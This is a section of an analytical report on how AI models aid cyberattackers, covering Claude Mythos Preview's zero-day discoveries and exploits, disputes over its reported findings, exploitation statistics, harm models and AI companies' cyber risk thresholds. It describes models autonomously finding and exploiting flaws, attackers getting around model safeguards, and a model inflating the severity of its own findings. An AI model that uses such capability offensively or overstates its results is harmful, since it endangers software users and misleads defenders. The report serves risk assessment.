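Verizon warned that AI was progressing so quickly that its assessment might be obsolete by the time the report came out. It advised watching whether more actors enter the higher risk categories, whether they seek help with a wider range of techniques, and whether their behaviour becomes more novel. The data end in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

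### What Mythos Preview found

A model that reproduces a known flaw may have learned it from its training data. To rule this out, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested Anthropic's model on zero-days, flaws that nobody had published, in real software. They gave it a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a security flaw. Separate copies of the model examined different files, starting with those most likely to contain a serious flaw, and another copy checked the resulting reports. In almost every case, no person intervened between the first instruction and the discovery.

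Three of the flaws show how much such discoveries can differ:

- *OpenBSD*, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over a network.
- *FFmpeg*, a program library that most large video services use, had a 16-year-old flaw that automated testing and human reviewers had missed. The researchers think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.
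- *FreeBSD*, another operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw that gave anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. Mythos Preview also wrote the exploit by itself.

The ages of these flaws are limited evidence of the skill needed to find them. A flaw can survive for 17 years because experts keep missing it or because no expert reads that code. The researchers call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward, so it may have survived because no expert had looked. The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence of unusual skill because people have tested that software exceptionally thoroughly, but it is the least useful of the three to an attacker.

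Mythos Preview improved more clearly at exploiting flaws. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. This test did not measure discovery, because the model started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. To test discovery and exploitation together, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, where open-source programs take in outside data. Opus 4.6 never gained complete control of a program, while Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched targets.

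The model had less success against Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. It found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that gave someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. Many of these had to combine two to four flaws.

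### How well the findings held up

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published these results in April, so it had good reason to withhold the details, but outsiders could check very little. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company was asking people to trust it. He also flatly rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

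More evidence came from Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the serious ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% of those assessed were real, and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

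Patrick Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts 26,153 claimed findings, of which only 2,736 had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. (Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes, a discrepancy that Garrity could not explain.)

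The ledger neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings are real. Garrity doubts the claim because the ledger has more withdrawals than fixes. But the 245 withdrawals are only 9% of the ledger, so the claim could still be true if nearly all the undecided findings turn out to be real. Withdrawing a false report is probably quicker than fixing a real flaw, and the low number of fixes also reflects how long it takes people to check and repair software.

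The evidence on severity is worse for Anthropic. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

Mythos Preview found many real flaws that nobody had reported, but probably only about half as many serious ones as its own ratings suggest. Other people could also have found some of the flaws. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of those in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had evidently found those 18 or fixed them by accident.

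Anthropic's tests on known Firefox flaws also partly support Schneier's view, because Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at triggering the flaws and fell far behind only at writing full exploits.

### Comparison with the best human researchers

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 Firefox flaws, which it fixed in a single release. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the company had not seen any flaw "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". The article adds that no human team could have found so many so quickly.

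SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three of its more than 40 entries, so many of the 271 were probably minor. The Decoder reports that Mozilla built a system in which the model wrote and ran tests to confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it. Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 in an earlier release, but some of that increase may be due to Mozilla's system rather than the model.

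Mozilla's comparison with elite researchers was also made in hindsight, and once somebody has explained a flaw, it's easy to believe that a good researcher would have found it. A better test would be to give experts the same code and a fixed amount of time, then see which flaws only the model found. That still wouldn't show whether the experts would have found those flaws with more time.

Professional testers told Carlini and colleagues that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken the testers weeks. That saves a lot of time, but it counts as automation uplift because the testers thought they could do the work themselves.

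### Later models

The newest comparable results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The security company Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges involving real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. But most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any Elite challenges. Irregular is still reporting the flaws to the affected companies, so outsiders can't yet judge how difficult they were.

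ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, an academic test of turning flaws into exploits. A perfect score means the test can no longer measure improvement. The score also provides little evidence about Astra's ability to find flaws, because the test supplies them.

It is unclear whether the techniques that Astra and its successor devised on AISI's Zero Energy range were new to the security field or just improvised for the occasion. If they were new to the field, they would be stronger evidence of new capability.

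### Zero-days in real attacks

Tests show what a model can do for researchers. Counting the zero-days attackers use is one way to find out whether they are benefiting too. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a public fix was available. The yearly totals below come from SecurityWeek, and the 2026 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

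| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6 or 7 |
| 2025 | 90 | 8 |
| January to July 2026 | About 66, calculated from Google's averages | 9 or 10 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Without August, 2026 would look only slightly worse than 2023. Zero-day attacks come in clusters, so a jump from nine or ten to 22 could more easily arise by chance than if the attacks were independent, in which case it would be very unlikely. SecurityWeek notes that attackers targeting mobile phones often chain three or more flaws for a single goal, so one operation can add several to the count. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google's researchers also warn that monthly figures depend on when companies disclose flaws and on spikes in attackers' campaigns.

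Even a lasting increase would not show how much AI contributed, because Google's count measures how often attackers exploit unknown flaws, not how they found them. Public records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, and investigators had traced fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days to a particular attacker. Investigators can sometimes infer AI's involvement from the exploit code, as Google did with the criminal zero-day it reported in May 2026. But they need to obtain the code, and attackers can remove many of the clues by cleaning it up first.

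The count also misses zero-days that nobody notices. Steve Povolny, a researcher at Exabeam, gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small increase up to August. Either AI was not yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or spies and brokers were using it to find large numbers of them and keeping them secret. He thought the second explanation was less likely because so many legitimate researchers were also searching with AI.

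Another possibility is that defenders are finding the flaws first. Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to its Chrome browser, 401 of them reported by its own staff, according to The Business Times. A flaw that Google fixes before any attacker finds it never becomes a zero-day in these statistics. A model could therefore be very good at discovering flaws while the number of zero-day attacks stayed flat or fell.

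Discoveries by defenders can also help attackers. Hacktron's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within a week. They exploited it as an n-day, a flaw that is already publicly known, so they didn't need any ability to discover flaws themselves.

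Google thinks n-days explain most of the recent growth in exploitation. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Excluding zero-days, the average rose from roughly two or three a month to seven. In TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse fixes and published exploits than to discover new flaws. However, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase by late July.

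### Can enough automation produce something new?

The Mythos Preview results are a basis for objecting to any separation of automation from new capability. If finding a zero-day is routine search, then a system that can search cheaply enough will eventually find vulnerabilities that nobody else has found, without any special ability.

The OpenBSD search fits this description. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about 1,000 times for a total of less than $20,000, and it found the crash flaw and several dozen other issues. The run that found the crash flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. If each run had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of finding it and 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance. A model can also examine files that human researchers skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. The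 FreeBSD flaw may have survived for that reason.

Some attackers already work on this scale, at least with known flaws. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

Scale can also make a bigger difference when an attack needs several flaws at once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that breaking into a phone requires three different kinds of flaw, and a team has a 10% chance of having a usable one of each kind. If the chances are independent, the team has all three only 0.1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80% just by making an ordinary search more productive, the team has all three 51% of the time.

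The objection is partly right, but it assumes that each attempt has some chance of success, and for many kinds of search that chance is practically zero. Automated tools had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated video files without triggering the flaw that Mythos Preview found. The flaw appeared only if a single frame had more than 65,000 sections, and real video uses a handful. Random testing would be extremely unlikely to produce such a frame, but somebody who understood the code could work out that it would cause trouble. Mythos Preview needed that kind of understanding as well as many attempts.

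Search at scale also needs an easy way to check the results. When a program misuses its memory, existing tools can detect the error automatically, so a model can make thousands of wrong guesses without a person having to check each one. A logic flaw, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for such flaws. If a person has to examine every suspected flaw, human labour again limits the search.

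Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that only make an attack tedious from those that put a hard barrier in its way. They expect models to weaken the first kind considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. Several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit of Linux, which suggests that repeated attempts help less against the second kind, although a more capable model might still get through.

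It's harder to say how much of the difference between models is due to scale. Opus 4.6 never gained complete control of a program in about 7,000 runs, but this is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,300. With enough extra runs, it might have matched Mythos Preview's ten successes. A direct test would give the weaker model ten or a hundred times the budget. If it caught up, scale would be a good explanation for the difference. If its results levelled off, the newer model would have an ability that more attempts could not replace.

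A large number of results also doesn't guarantee novelty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes an experiment in which the researcher Sean Heelan gave two AI systems a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. The systems wrote more than 40 exploits under various security protections, all for that same vulnerability.

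Enough automation can therefore find new flaws, and sometimes combinations of flaws that almost no team could have assembled before. Such a combination would count as new-capability uplift even if a good researcher could have found each flaw separately. There is much less evidence that automation at scale produces new techniques. How much attackers would gain from a large stock of flaws depends partly on their aims. An extortion gang can do a great deal of damage with one good zero-day, but a state that wanted access to every major browser and phone at once would need dozens, and would have to keep replacing them as defenders fixed them.

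## Can the two kinds of uplift be compared on one scale?

An extortion gang that uses AI to attack ten times as many small companies has gained something very different from a state that uses it to break into a power grid for the first time. One way to compare them is to estimate expected yearly harm, the average damage that a kind of attack does in a year:

*Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

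Both kinds of uplift can change any of the four factors, but they tend to change them differently.

| Factor | Automation uplift | New-capability uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Rises when people with less skill can attack | Starts low, because hardly anyone has the ability |
| Attempts per attacker | Rises when agents take over human work | Often low, because each attempt may reveal the method to defenders |
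| Chance of success | Rises if agents are reliable, and falls if they are noisy | Can jump from almost zero, until defenders adapt |
| Damage per success | May fall on average as attackers move on to smaller victims | Can rise a lot if attackers reach targets that nobody could reach before |

The factors also affect each other. For example, cheaper attempts make poorer victims worth attacking, so a rise in attempts can lower the average damage.

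Total harm is the sum of this product over every kind of attack. Automation mostly raises the numbers for attacks that already happen, whereas a new capability adds an attack whose expected harm was zero or close to it. The two must be compared by the amount of harm each adds rather than by percentage increase, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

### An invented comparison

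Suppose 100 criminals each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. AI could automate the existing attack, which brings in 50 more criminals and lets each of them make 100 attempts. Or it could give five groups a new way to break into targets where a single success does $50 million of damage.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
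|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 5% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Baseline attack, automated | 150 | 100 | 5% | $100,000 | $75 million |
| New capability, defenders unprepared | 5 | 4 | 25% | $50 million | $250 million |
| New capability, defenders prepared | 5 | 4 | 2% | $50 million | $20 million |

Automation adds $65 million to the baseline. The new capability adds $250 million, almost four times as much, even though it leads to five successful attacks a year, compared with 750 under automation. But if defenders cut the new capability's success rate to 2%, it adds $20 million, less than a third of what automation adds. Below a success rate of 6.5%, automation adds more.

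So knowing that an attack is new doesn't tell us whether it will do more harm than a large number of familiar ones. In this example, the answer depends on how well defenders respond, which is very hard to predict for an attack nobody has seen yet. It also depends on how fast they respond. If they take two months to adapt, a new attack that works 25% of the time before then and 2% of the time afterwards does about $58 million of harm in a year, which is less than automation does. If they take three months, it does about $78 million, which is more than automation does.

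Defenders can respond to automation too. If they cut the success rate of the automated attacks from 5% to 2%, those attacks do $30 million of harm. That is $20 million above the original baseline, the same increase that the new capability causes at 2%. Assuming that defenders adapt to only one of the two would therefore determine which one appears more harmful.

The two kinds of uplift also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. Automation produces hundreds of small losses, so the total would be similar from year to year. With 20 attempts a year at a 2% chance of success each, the new capability would cause a loss of $50 million or more in about one year in three and no loss in the other years. A government may reasonably worry more about the new capability even when its average loss is lower.

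Finally, the effects of the two kinds of uplift multiply when both apply to the same attack. If automation let each of the five groups make 20 attempts instead of four, they would do $1.25 billion of harm with the new capability at a 25% success rate, provided there were enough equally valuable victims. Dividing that sum between the two kinds of uplift would make little sense.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

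The most detailed attempt to fill in the formula with real numbers is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method into scenarios, then kept nine that were realistic, had been common in the past, and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, the results can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

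For each scenario they estimated the four factors in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. One scenario has ransomware gangs of about ten people exploiting flaws in the public-facing systems of small and medium-sized companies. Its baseline looks like this:

- *Attackers: 10.* The researchers assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from its developers and that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then took the 40% that go after companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% that get in through a software flaw.
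- *Attempts: 200 a year each.* The gang's working hours suggested a limit of about 150, while counts of known victims suggested about 350.
- *Chance of success: 6.4%.* This is the product of the chances of nine steps, such as 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for spreading through the network.
- *Damage: about $0.8 million.* Recovery costs make up $650,000 of this. The average ransom adds only $165,000, because most victims don't pay.

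Multiplied together, these give about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that if everyone who rents ransomware earned as much as these gangs, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024, so the baseline is at least plausible. But some of the inputs are uncertain. Estimates of the share of attacks that involve both theft and encryption range from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources count different things. Using 80% instead of 40% would double the estimated harm.

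Murray and colleagues then linked AI ability to each factor using two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as how many gangs there would be, or how often they would get in, if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

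A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the experts' answers. In each of 100,000 runs, it picked one expert, drew a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results give a range of possible yearly harm.

### Results for the nine scenarios

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level represents the best systems of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI agent found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws. The upper level represents a system that can reliably solve all the tasks. Given how much models have improved since 2025, the upper level is probably the better guide to late 2026.

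| Scenario | Estimated harm with AI of 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur phishes a company and alters an invoice | Rose the most | Many more attacks, with better-researched emails |
| Small group buys passwords, steals data and extorts the victim | Rose | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Small group steals passwords by phishing and sells them | Rose | Gains in some factors outweighed losses in others |
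| Gang floods a company's servers with traffic | Rose | Gains in some factors outweighed losses in others |
| Ransomware gang attacks smaller companies | Rose | More attackers and more successes |
| Ransomware gang attacks large companies | Fell | Hardly any new attackers, and lower expected ransoms |
| State-level team sabotages a small power utility | Rose | Successes rose more than against large utilities |
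| State-level team sabotages a large power utility | Rose | Little help with sophisticated exploits until the upper level |
| Top state agency steals defence secrets | Fell | All four factors fell slightly |

Estimated harm was even higher at the upper level. The researchers found no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

They also calculated how much each factor contributed, comparing the logarithms of the increases because the factors multiply. In the invented example above, automation multiplied the number of attackers by 1.5 and the attempts per attacker by 5, so this method would attribute about 20% of the increase to the number of attackers and about 80% to attempts per attacker. Across the nine scenarios no factor stood out, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimators thought that gangs would limit their attacks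 to avoid the police and lacked the infrastructure for many more. The ARTEX campaigns of 2026, in which single groups went after hundreds of organisations, suggest that these assumptions were too cautious.

Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move up to larger victims, and this test comes closest to measuring a new ability. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of such a move. In the power utility pair, more attackers went after large utilities, particularly at the upper level of AI, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large utilities than for small ones. Even a clear result would mostly have counted as automation uplift as defined here, because other attackers can already break into large companies.

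The estimated fall in espionage is harder to believe. The reasoning was that AI tools would mislead elite spies or slow them down a little. Small losses compound when the factors are multiplied, so a 10% drop in each of four factors would reduce harm by 34%. But an agency that found the tools unhelpful could stop using them. The state group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 evidently thought Claude was worth using.

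Part of the fall also comes from how the estimators expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The simulation calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing the total by six, which gives 13.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated harm then drops by about a quarter, although the most likely number of attackers hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues noticed this effect in their own results.

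### Who made the estimates

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took a lot of work because each person had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks each.

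For the other eight scenarios, five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 served in place of experts, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

To see how well this worked, the researchers had the model estimate the ransomware scenario too. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's. If the same bias affected the other scenarios, AI adds considerably more harm than the table shows.

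The human estimates may still be wrong. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answers for every level of AI. Experts whose views were far from the group's should have been less confident, but some were not.

The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against smaller companies, 90% of the simulated results with 2025 AI fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold difference, and the most likely value was $103 million. With the upper level of AI, the most likely value was $196 million. So the apparent effect of much better AI is a doubling, while the uncertainty about either figure is a hundred times larger than that. (These figures come from the simulated experts, and the human ones were even less sure about very large losses.)

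The effect of AI may still be easier to estimate than the harm itself. If nobody knows whether there are 5 gangs or 40, that uncertainty affects the results with and without AI equally, so much of it cancels out in their ratio. The numbers are therefore more useful for ranking scenarios than for deciding whether a particular AI system is too dangerous to release. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

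The model has more basic gaps for comparing the two kinds of uplift. It leaves out how defenders would respond, which decided the outcome of the invented comparison. It also excludes entirely new threats. The researchers' example is amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline has no such attackers or attempts, so there is no number for AI to multiply, and any number an expert supplied would be close to a guess. The model can't include attacks that nobody has imagined. The scale can accommodate both kinds of uplift, but at present only automation has data that can be placed on it.

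### What capability scores leave out

The model's starting point is also open to an objection. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat an LLM's success on hacking tests as a measure of danger, when a proper risk assessment also has to cover how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection, and test scores provide little information about these factors.

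Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, even though studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If losing free domain names could reduce phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test that rewards convincing emails would measure the wrong skill.

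The phishing counts are weaker evidence than they seem because they mostly reflect the number of attempts. Better emails could raise the chance of success or the damage per success without changing the count. The figures also predate the agents of 2025 and 2026, which attackers have clearly adopted. But the argument doesn't depend on phishing. A high score is still weak evidence of harm if the tested stage was never what limited attackers or if they have no use for the help.

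Swanda later co-authored the SaferAI model, which partly answers the objection. It estimates the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately instead of inferring danger directly from a score. The human experts also raised limits that no hacking test would reveal. Two of these would remain even with better AI: the ransomware group LockBit required new partners to deposit one bitcoin, and a gang without a reputation may struggle to convince victims that paying will help.

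However, the model derives every factor from the two hacking benchmarks. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench, whose puzzles include cryptography, and they admit that it fits poorly. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, yet the scenario with the largest increase was phishing, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda use as a warning. The SaferAI scenario involves researching a particular company and altering a real invoice, which gives AI more to do than mass phishing does, so the two are not quite in conflict. But the SaferAI figure is a language model's estimate of what hacking scores imply about fraud, so the objection applies most strongly to the phishing result.

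The model also assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and has got past any safeguards, so it doesn't account for adoption. In the invented example, full automation raises harm from $10 million to $75 million. If AI use were only 30% of the way to full automation, harm would be $29.5 million (70% of the first figure plus 30% of the second). Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for whether attackers can access a capable model, but they left it out because people could still get around even the leading models' safeguards.

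Better data could replace some of the opinions. Trials like RAND's could measure how much AI changes novices' success rates, and investigators' records could show how many attackers use AI and how often. Neither source would help much in assessing a capability that attackers do not have yet.

### When defenders gain capacity too

Expected harm also depends on how much AI helps defenders. In the invented example, automation multiplies the number of attacks by 7.5, so defenders would have to cut the success rate from 5% to about 0.7% to return expected harm to its original level. Whether that is realistic depends on how the balance between attackers and defenders shifts when AI makes both more capable.

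Researchers usually discuss this as the "offense-defense balance". Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the phrase can refer to how tempting, damaging, or difficult attacks are. These correspond to different factors in the formula, so one can improve while another gets worse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In their simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growth in investment on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They suggest this may help explain the effects of AI that "in essence scale up existing capabilities", which is close to what automation uplift means here.

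A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
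| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding flaws, attackers rarely find any. As both improve, attackers find more flaws, and defenders still miss many of them. Eventually defenders find almost all the flaws and few remain. The same improvement in AI can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

The benefit to defenders depends on the number of flaws being limited. If programmers add new ones as fast as others disappear, the program may never reach the bottom of the table. The pattern also may not hold in other kinds of conflict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found a good deal of variation, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. Both sides in the example also use the same kind of search. If AI gave attackers a method that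 defenders could not copy or detect, more searching by defenders might not help.

A bigger problem is that defenders may not fix every flaw they find. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but the defender fixes only half of those it finds, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 9% to 99.9%. Even if the defender fixes 90% of them, the chance is still 68%.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, treat the question as an economic one, since finding, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws all have costs. They complain that headlines about AI focus on capability and rarely cover costs and incentives. The backlog of Mythos Preview findings suggests that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

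Organisations also differ in how much they invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies spend money on defence. A browser maker that uses AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws may already be near the bottom of the table. A small hospital that installs those fixes months late benefits much less from them.

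## How do AI companies' risk thresholds treat the two?

Estimates of yearly harm are too uncertain for AI companies to use in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, so most rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares this approach with several alternatives. Computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but a model that took more of it isn't always more dangerous. A limit on risk would target harm directly, but it would depend on the same uncertain estimates. Capability is a compromise because companies can test it and it tracks danger better than computing power does.

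No company in the Forum's February 2026 comparison has separate cyber thresholds for automation and for new capability. OpenAI comes closest, but its definitions also mix the two.

### Common practice

The Forum found that most companies worry about models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and about models that carry out a whole attack without human help. A model could do either just by automating methods that attackers already have.

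Companies' thresholds address new capabilities mainly through zero-days. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign, and the Forum describes it as a jump from exploiting known weaknesses to finding "entirely new attack vectors". That description overstates how new zero-days are, since exploiting a new flaw usually involves a familiar technique. A useful threshold therefore has to specify which zero-days count, such as those in well-defended software or those that a model finds in large numbers.

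The Forum acknowledges that much of the wording is vague. Companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without saying how much that is, and they have not agreed on what makes a target well protected. Most of the policies also concentrate on attackers with little skill and pay less attention to elite state teams. This gap matters particularly for new capabilities, because an elite team already has most of the known methods, and a method that nobody has yet would be one of the more valuable things AI could give it.

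### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. A High model significantly increases "existing risk vectors" for severe harm, and a Critical model creates a "qualitatively new threat vector". This suggests that High is about automation and Critical is about new capability. The definitions for cyberattacks fit that reading only in part:

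- *High.* The model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from running more operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning ones with decent security. It might also automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks.
- *Critical.* The model finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turns them into working exploits without human intervention. Alternatively, it needs only a broad goal to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets.

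OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about automation, and the company's stated worry at this level is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. But the useful flaws a model discovers can include zero-days, so a model could also reach High by doing something new, such as finding flaws that experts had missed for years.

The zero-day part of Critical has the opposite problem. It reads like a more demanding version of High, with more targets, better defences and no human help. Elite researchers already find and exploit zero-days in hardened software, so a model could come close to this threshold by doing their work unaided. The quantity would be new, since probably no attacker, or almost none, can produce working exploits for many critical systems on demand.

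Only the half of the Critical definition about new strategies explicitly requires novelty, and it also requires autonomy. Suppose a model invented a new attack method, and a state team needed weeks of its own work to carry it out. The model would clearly have given the team a new capability, but it wouldn't clearly meet either half of the Critical definition. It might not meet the High threshold either, since it wouldn't have helped anyone run more operations.

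OpenAI blurs the distinction further when it decides which risks to track. A risk has to be "net new", meaning that attackers could not produce the outcome without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. The test includes whether the outcome was possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A familiar attack therefore counts as new if AI makes it cheap enough or puts it within a novice's reach. This is a sensible way to account for automation, but it means that "new" in OpenAI's policy covers much of what this report calls automation uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise puts lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact in a single risk category.

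### The evidence for each designation

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and, by December, was planning as though each new model could be High.

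Scores like these show that models were improving quickly at hacking puzzles. They are weaker evidence that a model removes a bottleneck in real operations, which the High threshold requires. But a precautionary designation requires only a reasonable chance that the model has this ability, and a rise from 27% to 76% in three months was a good reason to suspect that it did. By September, newer models did so well on two of the tests for High that OpenAI retired those tests.

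The case for calling GPT-6 Astra Critical was more direct. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It designated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The best evidence is a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Researchers who use AI to look for flaws normally steer it away from dead ends and suggest where to look. In this test, OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results but could not offer ideas. They gave it a goal, the source code, copies of the program and standard research tools.

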